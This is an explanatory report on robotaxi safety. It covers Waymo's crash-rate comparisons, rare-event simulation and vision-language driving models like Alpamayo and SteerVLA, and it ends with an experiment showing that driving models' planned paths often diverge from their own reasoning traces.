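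Another reply is that most new events are harmless. A car that meets its first pedestrian in a dinosaur costume only has to treat that person as a pedestrian. Pal and colleagues weight each unfamiliar state by the harm it could cause, and a company can do the same with its log. If 17 of the 1,700 one-off events in the earlier example could have seriously injured someone, the fleet should expect only about eight or nine of the 850 new events each quarter to be dangerous, which is a far smaller problem but still a serious one. Koopman uses the same principle to argue that an event that can kill needs a safe response even if it is rare.

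A car could also respond safely to a situation it has never seen by noticing that the situation is unusual. Koopman recalls seeing a person beside a road and a dog in the middle of it. Something seemed wrong, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a leash he could not see, and driving between the dog and the person would have caught the leash. To react this way, software would need a reliable signal that a scene is unfamiliar, but Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes.

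### What the crash record shows

Waymo answers the heavy-tail argument by saying that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime. The newest comparison on its safety hub covers the 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
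| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards because about 32% of these crashes go unreported to the police. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study in which Kusano, Scanlon and other researchers working with Waymo analysed its first 56.7 million miles.

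The differences are too large to be luck. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, but they had about three. The exact reduction is uncertain with so few crashes, but it is probably between 85% and 99%. The cars also haven't shifted the danger to people outside them. The hub lists 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

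The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has too few miles. It does not adjust for the time of day, and it combines many versions of the software. A serious injury counts only if Waymo can obtain the police report in time. The hub has no separate result for deaths, because the cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Its evidence on deaths is instead a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

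Zipper (January 2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. The evidence now strongly favours Waymo for injury crashes on city streets, but Zipper's caution still holds for deaths and for freeways.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them is right for estimating how robotaxis affect public safety, but it does not show how robotaxis compare with an attentive driver. In some of its other tests, Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

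### Safer on average, worse in strange situations

A fleet can have a far better record than human drivers and still make mistakes that no attentive person would. The totals in the table below are Waymo's rates for crashes with any injury, but the division between ordinary and strange situations is invented.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary situations | 3.72 | 0.37 |
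| In strange situations | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Total | 3.77 | 0.67 |

In strange situations, these robotaxis are six times as dangerous as human drivers, but they have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Most human crashes happen in ordinary traffic, when someone looks away, drives too fast or misjudges a gap, and software is good at avoiding those. This explanation fits Waymo's largest advantage, which is in crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Its cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The low total is therefore weak evidence of how the cars handle strange situations, which account for too few human crashes to affect it much.

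Many failures in strange situations don't appear in crash statistics. The hub counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it leaves out a delayed ambulance, a drive through a closed freeway lane, or an illegal pass of a school bus that hits nobody.

Koopman therefore treats a lower average as a starting point in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* Koopman and Widen add other conditions, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people and not driving negligently. Waymo's pedestrian figures suggest that it meets the first condition, but driving past a stopped school bus is hard to reconcile with the second. Koopman (2024) also expects people to judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. This is a poor way to measure safety because it ignores the crashes that software prevents. It is still useful for finding faults, because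 a mistake that any attentive driver would have avoided usually has an identifiable cause.

### How far more data improves the driving

Low crash rates do not show how much a company would gain from more data. The best published evidence on that comes from a Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 networks of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human test drivers. Each network received five seconds of a scene and predicted how the road users in it would move over the next eleven seconds.

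The prediction error fell steadily as the researchers increased the computing power, the size of the network and the amount of data together. It followed the curve

error = a × C^b + L

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants (b is negative), and L is a floor that the error approaches but does not cross. On such a curve, progress becomes steadily more expensive. If ten times the computing power removes a third of the avoidable error, removing a third of the remainder takes ten times as much again.

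The networks that predicted better also drove better. The researchers adapted them to drive a simulated car and counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along a similar curve. Earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving, so this result strongly supports the case for more data.

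Data about other road users helped too. A network that had never trained on the Waymo car's own movements still learned to predict them, and ten miles of data about others helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from elsewhere might help less.

The study provides less evidence about strange situations, because it counted failures across a set of interesting and varied scenes, and the total could fall even if the strangest scenes did not improve. Baniodeh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zheng and others, who improved performance considerably by raising the share of rare scenes in the training data. The kind of driving a company records may therefore matter as much as the number of miles.

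The networks' inputs also limited what they could learn. They received the positions, sizes and speeds of road users, along with road lines and traffic lights, but no camera images. Floodwater or a fire hose would have appeared in the data only through its effect on traffic, so more miles in the same format would not teach a network to recognize either one. The researchers suspect that this narrow input, the limited dataset and the overlap between examples explain much of the floor L. If so, richer data could lower it.

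### Simulating what rarely happens

A simulator can generate dangerous behaviour more often than it really occurs and then correct for the difference. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly, 2018) used this method, called importance sampling. Suppose one driver in 10,000 cuts in sharply, but the simulator makes one in ten do so. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash in the final estimate. On a highway scenario, the method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation and at least 10 times faster than driving on real roads.

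The correction works only if engineers know how often the behaviour really occurs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates because they represent rare behaviour poorly. They propose a formula with one or two parameters that fits the rare extremes better. The formula describes unusual versions of normal driving, but engineers still cannot correct the frequency of an event that nobody has included.

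In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that draws on knowledge from outside driving. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo (2026) trained Genie 3 further to produce matching camera and lidar data. Example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

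Engineers can change the weather in these scenes with a written instruction, rearrange the road and other traffic, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different path. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. A company spokeswoman told TTNews that this lets Waymo explore situations its fleet has never observed.

Ten weeks after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo has not said whether it had trained that car's software on simulated floods, so the incident does not show that the simulator failed. But the car had detected the water and driven in anyway, which suggests that a useful flood simulation needs more than realistic pictures of water. The simulated car would also have to float, stall or drift as a real one does, since a simulator that let it drive through would reward the wrong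 decision. Waymo did not explain in its announcement how the model handles this. The lidar data may also be least accurate for scenes like floods, because the model had few real recordings to learn from.

### Whether a simulator can surprise its makers

Koopman's 2018 slides list a limitation of simulation: "Only tests things you have thought of!" This is true of a simulator that only replays scripted scenes, but less so of one that combines elements at random. Such a simulator can form about 1.3 million combinations of three from 200 ordinary elements, such as a hand-held sign, a parked ambulance or a dog. Nobody could have thought of them all, and some will probably confuse the driving software in ways its makers did not expect.

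A generative model can go further by adding details that nobody requested. Waymo's published examples don't show this very well, because most of them look like things an engineer would think to request. Dashcam videos are more promising, because they record surprising events that engineers only have to find, not imagine. Koopman expects generated data to help with unusual combinations but doubts it will be enough, because a model that learns from statistical patterns will also tend to miss what is rare in its own training data.

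Even when a simulator produces an unexpected scene, something has to recognise whether the car responded badly. Software can detect a collision, but it needs a rule or an example from a person to recognise that a car should have stayed behind a line of cones or off a fire hose. If each of the 1.3 million combinations ran for 30 seconds, 1,000 processors could finish them in about 11 hours, but a person who spent one minute judging each result would need about 11 years of full-time work.

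## Driving models that bring knowledge from text and images

Most drivers know not to drive over a fire hose, even if they have never seen one on the road, because they have learned about hoses from books, films and the news. The argument for giving driving models world knowledge is that they could learn the same way. A network trained on millions of descriptions and pictures of floods, crime scenes and trapped people would not need examples of each from traffic.

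### From a criticism to a design

Davis and Marcus described the lack of commonsense as a weakness of AI research, and both later doubted that language models had fixed it. Many engineers now agree that it was a weakness but do not share their doubt about language models. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) credit models trained on web data with "powerful common-sense reasoning" and object only that these models lack the experience needed to control a vehicle.

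General knowledge could be an answer to Koopman's heavy-tail argument, because one piece of it applies to many kinds of surprise. For example, the knowledge that water's depth is hard to judge by looking applies to flooded underpasses, fords and burst mains. Text and video also have an advantage over driving logs, because people are more likely to report unusual events, such as a flooded street, than uneventful commutes. But people seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that a towed pickup will follow the tow truck.

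Slides titled *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke, give two examples of advice from a vision-language model. Asked whether a car may park in a certain spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday, the model answers that it may, for up to an hour. For a street with emergency responders, it advises slowing down, being ready to stop, avoiding hindering the response and considering another route. A driving instructor could have given the same advice, but it would not have helped much on Nueces Street in Austin, where a Waymo car hindered an ambulance by stopping.

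### From pixels to a path

The chip maker NVIDIA explains in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) how its vision-language-action model turns camera images into a path. Language models work with tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, so the model first has to convert the images into tokens too. It cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers and then merges neighbouring squares, so that one token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image 448 pixels wide and 280 high becomes

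(448 / 28) × (280 / 28) = 160 tokens

By default, the released model takes four recent frames from each of four cameras (NVIDIA, 2026). At this resolution, the 16 frames become 2,560 tokens. The model also takes the car's recent movement and, optionally, a route instruction.

A model's knowledge about fire hoses doesn't help if the hose is too small to see in its camera images. A hose full of water is about 7 centimetres thick. From 30 metres away, it would be about two pixels high in a 448-pixel image from the model's telephoto camera, and less than one pixel high in the wide-angle image. NVIDIA tested a more compact encoding, and the predicted paths were slightly more accurate with 8 tokens per image than with 160. But that accuracy was averaged over general driving, where losing a thin object on the road in the encoding hardly ever matters.

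The network next generates its reasoning trace one token at a time, and each token depends on the images and the tokens before it. A typical trace contains a decision and its cause, such as moving right within the lane to avoid construction barriers.

A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It has access to the larger network's internal record of the images and the trace, though whether the path really follows the trace is a separate question. Its output is a list of 64 accelerations and curvatures, one pair for every tenth of a second. Two simple rules turn the list into movement:

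new speed = speed + 0.1 × acceleration

new heading = heading + curvature × distance travelled

These rules keep the car from jumping sideways or turning on the spot, which a list of freely chosen points could require.

The action expert finds the 64 pairs by a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers mix a human driver's real path a with random numbers ε, and the network learns to predict the difference

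a − ε

which is the direction from the noise to the path. When driving, the network starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in five to ten small steps. Different noise can lead to different paths. This is useful when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of the two paths would run straight into it. In one comparison, 97% of the paths from flow matching had comfortable acceleration, against 44% when the network wrote its paths as tokens.

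### Imitation, labelled causes and rewards

NVIDIA built its driving model on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that it had trained further on 3.7 million questions about images and videos to teach it how the physical world behaves. *Alpamayo-R1* describes three more stages of training.

The first is imitation, in which the network learns to predict the path that the human driver took, using 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. Imitation teaches it what drivers do but not why. If a driver slows down at a green light because of an ambulance, a network that misses the connection may learn to slow down at green lights.

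In the next stage, the network trains on 700,000 video segments with labelled causes. The labeller first watches the two seconds before a decision and lists what might matter. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and chooses the driver's decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes. Someone who has already watched the whole clip may attribute the braking to a pedestrian who appeared only afterwards, and the network would learn to base its explanations on things not yet visible. Humans label about a tenth of the segments and large models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest, but both can only guess the driver's reasons.

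The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Part of the score comes from a large reasoning model, which grades the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one. Another part depends on whether the path matches the manoeuvre in the trace. The rest, called the safety reward in the table, penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

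| Rewards used | Path error | Grade of the trace | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 6.9% |
| Trace | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 5.8% |
| Trace and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 6.2% |
| Trace, match and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations made them much better but made the paths slightly worse, so a good explanation is weak evidence of good driving. The safety reward, which involves no language, reduced close encounters the most.

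Reinforcement learning is also meant to reduce hallucination, since a network that learns to write plausible text can mention things that are not in the scene or omit things that are. At one construction site, the model described an ordinary drive behind a red car and left out the barriers. After training with the trace reward, it mentioned them and planned to move right. Missing a barrier can cause a collision, and inventing an obstacle can cause the needless hard braking that Uber feared in 2018.

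In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect that models invent things because they rely on language patterns instead of what is in the image. They annotated 416,119 frames of rare situations, with up to five important objects in each, and trained models to mark where an object is before reasoning about it. Across eight models, the predicted paths improved and the reasoning traces became shorter, which saved an average of 0.32 seconds per frame. Marked locations also make invented objects easier to catch, because a person or a program can check whether anything is there.

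### What Alpamayo's results show

The reasoning traces helped most in difficult scenes. When *Alpamayo-R1* proposed six paths, the best one was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a version without traces, an improvement of 12%.

The simulated drives are less conclusive. In 75 difficult 20-second scenes, the share in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. But when NVIDIA left out close encounters with vehicles coming from behind, the two versions were practically equal, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

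NVIDIA has since renamed this model Alpamayo 1 and released two successors. The table uses NVIDIA's figures for the published versions.

| Model | Parameters | Path error (best of six) | Simulated driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 |

For version 1.5, NVIDIA kept the model the same size but replaced the underlying vision-language model and added reinforcement learning, and the driving score nearly doubled. More than tripling the number of parameters then reduced the path error by only half a centimetre and raised the driving score by 0.13, about as much as its margin of error.

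Knowing more about a scene is also different from driving well in it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports a score of 0.433 for the Alpamayo model and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on a test of reasoning about unusual road scenes. GPT-5.5 explained the scenes better even though NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo on roughly 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million reasoning traces.

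General models can be much worse than driving models at locating the objects they describe. NVIDIA had Alpamayo 2 Super and Qwen3-VL, a general model of similar size, draw boxes around objects in camera images. The score was the area shared by the drawn and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover together. Alpamayo scored 0.71 and Qwen3-VL 0.17. But a box in an image does not give the distance to the object, which a car needs to decide when to brake.

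Alpamayo 2 Super used about 72 GB of memory in NVIDIA's test, but the company's computer for cars has only 64 GB. NVIDIA therefore describes the published models as teachers. Through distillation, a carmaker can train a smaller student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs and run the student in the car. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with such students around the end of 2026 or early 2027. In November, it published a guide called *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). Distillation could lose the knowledge that makes the teacher attractive. A student trained mostly on ordinary scenes, for example, is unlikely to retain the teacher's knowledge of floods.

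### A slow model that steers a fast one

Engineers can pair the reasoning model with a separate, faster planner instead of shrinking the model. In what Hu and colleagues call a dual-system design, a slower vision-language model provides guidance, which the planner turns into a path. The planner can also enforce physical limits and safety rules that the language model's guidance might violate.

SteerVLA, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Microsoft, uses two copies of a small vision-language model with about a billion parameters. The high-level copy receives the front camera's image, the car's recent speeds and headings, and the route. It writes a reasoning trace and then a detailed instruction, for example to slow down quickly and move slightly right before a stop sign. The low-level copy does not receive the trace. It produces the path from the image and the instruction, so it does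 not have to infer why the car should slow down.

Gao and colleagues needed many examples of such instructions, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refine the short descriptions in an existing set of simulated drives. They gave Gemini each description along with the car's speed and heading over the next three seconds, and it added how sharply and cautiously the car moved.

SteerVLA achieved a driving score of 90.71 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 simulated routes, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, the best earlier system. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, reduced for each collision or traffic violation. The SteerVLA paper also classifies 11 types of scenario as long-tail.

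| Scenario | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.66 | 96.50 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.91 | 86.33 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.86 | 100.00 |
| Yielding to an emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.00 | 76.00 |
| Illegally parked vehicle | 10 | 96.00 | 100.00 |
| Crossing vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 71.94 | 72.06 |
| Car door opening | 5 | 92.00 | 92.00 |
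| Cyclist at the roadside | 10 | 88.00 | 88.00 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 5 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sudden hard braking | 5 | 100.00 | 98.86 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100.00 | 95.00 |
| Average over all routes | 80 | 83.87 | 91.91 |

Construction zones, accidents and blocked intersections account for about 98% of the net gain. In all three, the car has to work out how traffic will get past an obstruction, a judgement that reasoning should improve. Reasoning helped little or not at all where the car mainly had to react quickly. The lower score for jaywalking pedestrians could come from a single bad route. Several of the 11 types, such as an opening car door, are familiar to city drivers, and none involves floodwater, police tape or a fire hose.

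SteerVLA failed in two ways that are also problems on real streets. With only a front camera, it could not see emergency vehicles approaching from behind. It also recovered badly from its own mistakes, such as changing lanes too early, because its training drives came mostly from an expert driver who seldom made mistakes.

The largest obstacle to using SteerVLA in a real car is delay. The simulator pauses while the model computes a decision, but real traffic keeps moving. The table shows how long each system takes to make one decision and how far a car travels in that time at 45 mph, the speed of Uber's tests in Tempe.

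| System | Time | Distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 without a trace | 0.029 s | 0.6 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 with a 40-token trace | 0.099 s | 2 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 with the path also written as tokens | 0.312 s | 6 m |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 s | 50 m |

NVIDIA measured its times on a powerful workstation processor, while Gao and colleagues did not try to make their system fast. Most of Alpamayo-R1's delay comes from generating the trace, which takes about 1.75 milliseconds per token, so a 200-token trace would take 0.35 seconds.

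A delay of 2.5 seconds can be acceptable if the hazard stays in place. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph has a clear view of a flooded road 100 metres ahead. The car covers 45 metres while the slow model runs, which leaves just enough room to stop with gentle braking. Police cordons and closed lanes also stay in place long enough. But the woman in San Francisco landed in front of the Cruise car only 0.78 seconds before it hit her. A slow model could have helped only if it had detected earlier that a pedestrian stranded between moving cars was in danger.

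That works only if the fast part keeps driving while the slow part reasons. In SteerVLA, the low-level model waits for a new instruction at every step, so the system separates reasoning from driving but does not yet have the speed advantage.

### What runs in Waymo's cars

Waymo (2024) built its research model EMMA as a single network based on Google's Gemini and trained it to turn sensor data directly into a path. According to Vanhoucke, it received camera images, the route command and the car's past movement, and produced future waypoints. EMMA predicted paths well, but it could not use lidar or radar and could process only a few images at a time, according to TechYes (2024). Waymo acknowledged that the model needed more research before it could be used in practice. Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, still described a combined "Waymo Foundation Model" as an opportunity in a Waymo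 post that October.

That model existed by December 2025. Waymo describes a fast part that combines cameras, lidar and radar, and a slower vision-language model that uses camera images and was trained with Gemini. Both send their results to a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The slower part need not express its results in sentences, since a diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows it producing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the scene) as well as text. This arrangement avoids some of EMMA's limits, because the fast part supplies distances and reacts without waiting for the vision-language model.

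Waymo's posts strongly suggest that its robotaxis already use such a model. In the December post, Waymo explains that the largest versions do not fit in a car, so it distils them into smaller ones, and that the software in the car mirrors the structure of the large model. In August 2026, Waymo wrote in the present tense that vision-language models give hints to the "Driver", its name for the system that drives its cars. The cars therefore probably carry a vision-language model or a smaller network trained to imitate one. Waymo does not say in either post when it installed it, which software versions include it or how often its hints change what a car does.

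If it was running in 2026, it did not prevent failures in the situations it was meant for. In August, Waymo gave understanding a police officer's hand signals at a collision as an example of a useful hint. In November, the company recalled its software because cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo's other example, a burning vehicle with clear lanes beside it, resembles the flood in San Antonio. In both cases the car has room to continue but should not, because of what might happen if it does.

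The incidents don't show where the process broke down. The vision-language model may have misread the scene, its hint may have arrived too late, or the rest of the software may have given a correct hint too little weight. The San Antonio incident fits the last explanation best, because some part of the system had flagged the water as possibly impassable before the car drove in. If that explanation is right, a model with better knowledge of floods would not have helped unless Waymo also changed how the software used its hints.

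Avoiding some failures would also have required information that was not in the images. During the San Francisco blackout, a vision-language model given images of only the current junction could not have determined that the whole district had lost power. It would have needed a memory of earlier junctions or a message from Waymo to use its general knowledge of power cuts.

The public record is also one-sided. If a hint had made a car turn away from a flood, there would have been no recall or video, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many failures the model prevented.

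Waymo says the separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It could therefore block a path that a bad hint had steered towards a wall. It would help less when a hint is missing, because driving slowly into a flooded lane may not break traffic law or any limit that the layer checks. According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end systems that they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo told Axios that it had tried such systems without additional safeguards and that they did not meet its safety standard.

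### Testing what a model knows

Engineers can test a rule against emergency braking by checking the conditions that trigger the rule. When a model's knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, engineers have no such list of conditions to check. A model that correctly explains why a car should not enter a flooded underpass might still fail when the water reflects a streetlight or a van hides the water's edge, and engineers cannot test every variation.

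Using other models as judges makes it possible to test many more scenes, but the judges also make mistakes. In NVIDIA's check of its labels, GPT-5 and human evaluators agreed 92% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 judgements would include about 800 disagreements. A fleet operator would care most about rare scenes, where neither the judge nor the people checking it have much experience.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) explains that comparing a model's path with a recorded human path also misses how small errors build up on the road, because the recording does not change when the model chooses differently. The company trains newer models in a simulator where each action affects what happens next. This again raises the problem of making simulated floods and crowds behave realistically.

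### Knowledge that also comes from data

Adding driving data and adding world knowledge both rely on data, since a pretrained model's knowledge is learned from data too. They differ in where the examples come from and how widely each one applies. A driving log shows how one car got past one set of cones, while a manual on roadworks explains what the cones are for but not how hard to brake on a wet road.

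Training methods already mix general knowledge with driving data by having GPT-5 or Gemini label drives. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super for labelling too, and expects it to cut the work from months to days. This quickly passes on the labelling model's useful knowledge, but also its misunderstandings.

According to Gao and colleagues, a network can also lose abilities from its earlier training when it learns to produce driving actions, which are very different from text. They keep a separate high-level model partly for this reason. NVIDIA prevents the training of Alpamayo-R1's action expert from altering the vision-language model.

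More driving examples may also help little if the network is too small to use them. NVIDIA trained its smallest network on different amounts of video without increasing the total amount of training. Going from 500,000 to 2 million segments reduced the path error by less than 1%. In a separate test, replacing the smallest network with one 14 times as large reduced the error by 11%. The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of more data, because the network saw each segment less often when there were 2 million of them.

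The comparisons of SteerVLA with SimLingo, and of Alpamayo-R1 with and without reasoning traces, test the value of written reasoning and detailed instructions. None of these results measures how much knowledge from text and images contributes to driving, because SteerVLA and SimLingo start from the same pretrained model, and both versions of Alpamayo-R1 have a pretrained network. In Gao and colleagues' tests, splitting the system in two raised the driving score by 2.87 points, and better labels with reasoning traces added another 1.90.

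A direct test would be to remove every flooded road from a driving dataset and train two copies of the same network on the rest, only one of them pretrained on text and images. Both would then drive towards simulated water of different depths. If the pretrained copy stopped more often for deep water but no more often for puddles, the difference would have to come from its pretraining.

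## An experiment on whether driving models follow their own reasoning

Researchers can test whether a driving model follows its own reasoning by comparing its reasoning trace with the path it plans. Royden Wagner of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and colleagues did this with ten models in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. The models often planned a different action from the one in their reasoning trace.

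### A thousand scenes and a score

The researchers recorded drives around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest for two years from late 2023. They selected 1,000 nine-second scenarios and called the collection KITScenes LongTail. It includes road closures, crashes, snow, roadworks, overtaking at more than 100 km/h and a protest by climate activists, as well as some ordinary junctions. They kept 400 of the scenarios for testing.

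A model receives camera images, the car's movement over the past four seconds and an instruction, such as "overtake the truck on the right". It then plans the car's movement for the next five seconds. In some scenarios, an obstacle or oncoming traffic makes the instruction impossible to follow, and the model has to detect this.

Many benchmarks measure how far the planned path is from the path an expert drove, which penalises a model for choosing another sensible manoeuvre. Wagner and colleagues instead compare the plan with three reference paths per scenario. Their multi-maneuver score depends mainly on which reference is closest.

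| Closest reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| The expert's path | 10 |
| The expert's route at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable path that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of the references | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashing | 0 |

A jerky or winding path loses up to two points, except in the bottom two rows. A path that only partly matches a good reference gets part of that reference's score. For example, a path 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 points.

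The researchers checked the score against simulated drives. Its correlation with the simulator's driving score was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for the distance error. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in the driving score that each measure accounts for, about 35% and 20%. The new score is the better measure, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Comparing the text with the path

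To compare a trace with a path, the researchers describe both by choosing from five speed commands and five steering commands. Each scenario has four stated actions, with one speed command and one steering command for the first three seconds and one of each for the last two seconds.

A small language network converts the relevant part of the trace into a list of numbers and picks the command whose reference list is most similar. Fixed thresholds classify the path. At speeds up to 60 km/h, an average acceleration or deceleration of no more than 0.6 m/s² counts as maintaining speed, and a sideways shift of less than half a metre counts as going straight.

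In one example, a model correctly describes a closure ahead on the right side of its lane and writes that it will slow down and steer slightly left. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would match both stated actions if, for example, it slowed by 1 m/s² and moved a metre to the left, covering 25.5 metres in three seconds. The model's path instead keeps the same speed and goes straight, so the car would cover 30 metres towards the closure in that time and match neither action.

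### How often the models did what they wrote

The table shows the score for each model's path and how often the path carried out all four stated actions. The last column shows the score when the researchers executed the model's stated actions instead of its path.

| Model | Type | Score of the path | All four actions carried out | Score of the stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |
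| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 |
| OneVL | Driving | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 |
| AutoVLA | Driving | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | Robotics | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 |

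UniAD, an earlier end-to-end model that writes no reasoning, scored 3.29. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The Alpamayo models and OneVL did better than UniAD, but AutoVLA did worse. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. For example, UniAD learned from drives in Boston and Singapore, a far smaller dataset than Alpamayo 2's.

Even the best scores are low. The researchers take a mean of about 4 as a sign that the typical path is safe but ignores the instruction. The medians seem less reassuring, since Alpamayo 2's was 3.5, the score for a path that matches none of the references. If its paths had all scored either 3.5 or 10, its mean of 5.06 would imply that only 24% matched the expert's.

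The 14% figure for Alpamayo 2 understates how often its paths carried out individual actions, because a single mismatch among the four actions counts as a failure. On average, its paths carried out 56% of the actions. If the four actions were independent, a 56% chance of carrying out each would give only a 10% chance of carrying out all four.

A high rate may not be a good sign either. Of the models tested, Cosmos-Reason2 most often carried out all its stated actions, but it also tended to copy the car's past movement into its plan. The researchers replaced such copies with a path at constant speed and heading. If the action stated in the trace was also to carry on as before, it would match that path without any real planning.

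### Whether the text or the path was better

To find out which was better, the researchers used a simple motion model that treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel. The model turns each command into a fixed amount of movement. Below 60 km/h, for example, "decelerate slightly" means braking at about 1.3 m/s² and "steer slightly to the left" means a shift of about a metre.

Executing the stated actions this way improved the average score of eight of the ten models. Excluding ties, the stated actions beat AutoVLA's own path 86% of the time. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models reason adequately but are bad at turning their decisions into paths.

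The motion model could explain part of the improvement. It always produces a smooth, drivable path, and Molmo2-ER, which had the worst paths, gained the most. A useful control would be to execute actions the model wrote for a different scene. If the resulting paths also beat the model's own, the improvement would not come from the reasoning.

The two Alpamayo models scored worse when the researchers executed the models' stated actions instead of their planned paths. The researchers infer that these models plan better than they reason, but the motion model may be the cause here too. Even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 when the researchers reduced them to commands and executed them this way, although the expert's original path would score 10. That 4.07-point loss is much larger than the 0.37-point gap between Alpamayo 2's path and its stated actions.

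### Driving without the reasoning

If the path depended on the trace, removing the trace should change the driving. It made little difference in the four driving models.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

Most of these changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Alpamayo 2 also still outperforms UniAD without written reasoning, which is evidence that the reasoning doesn't explain its lead.

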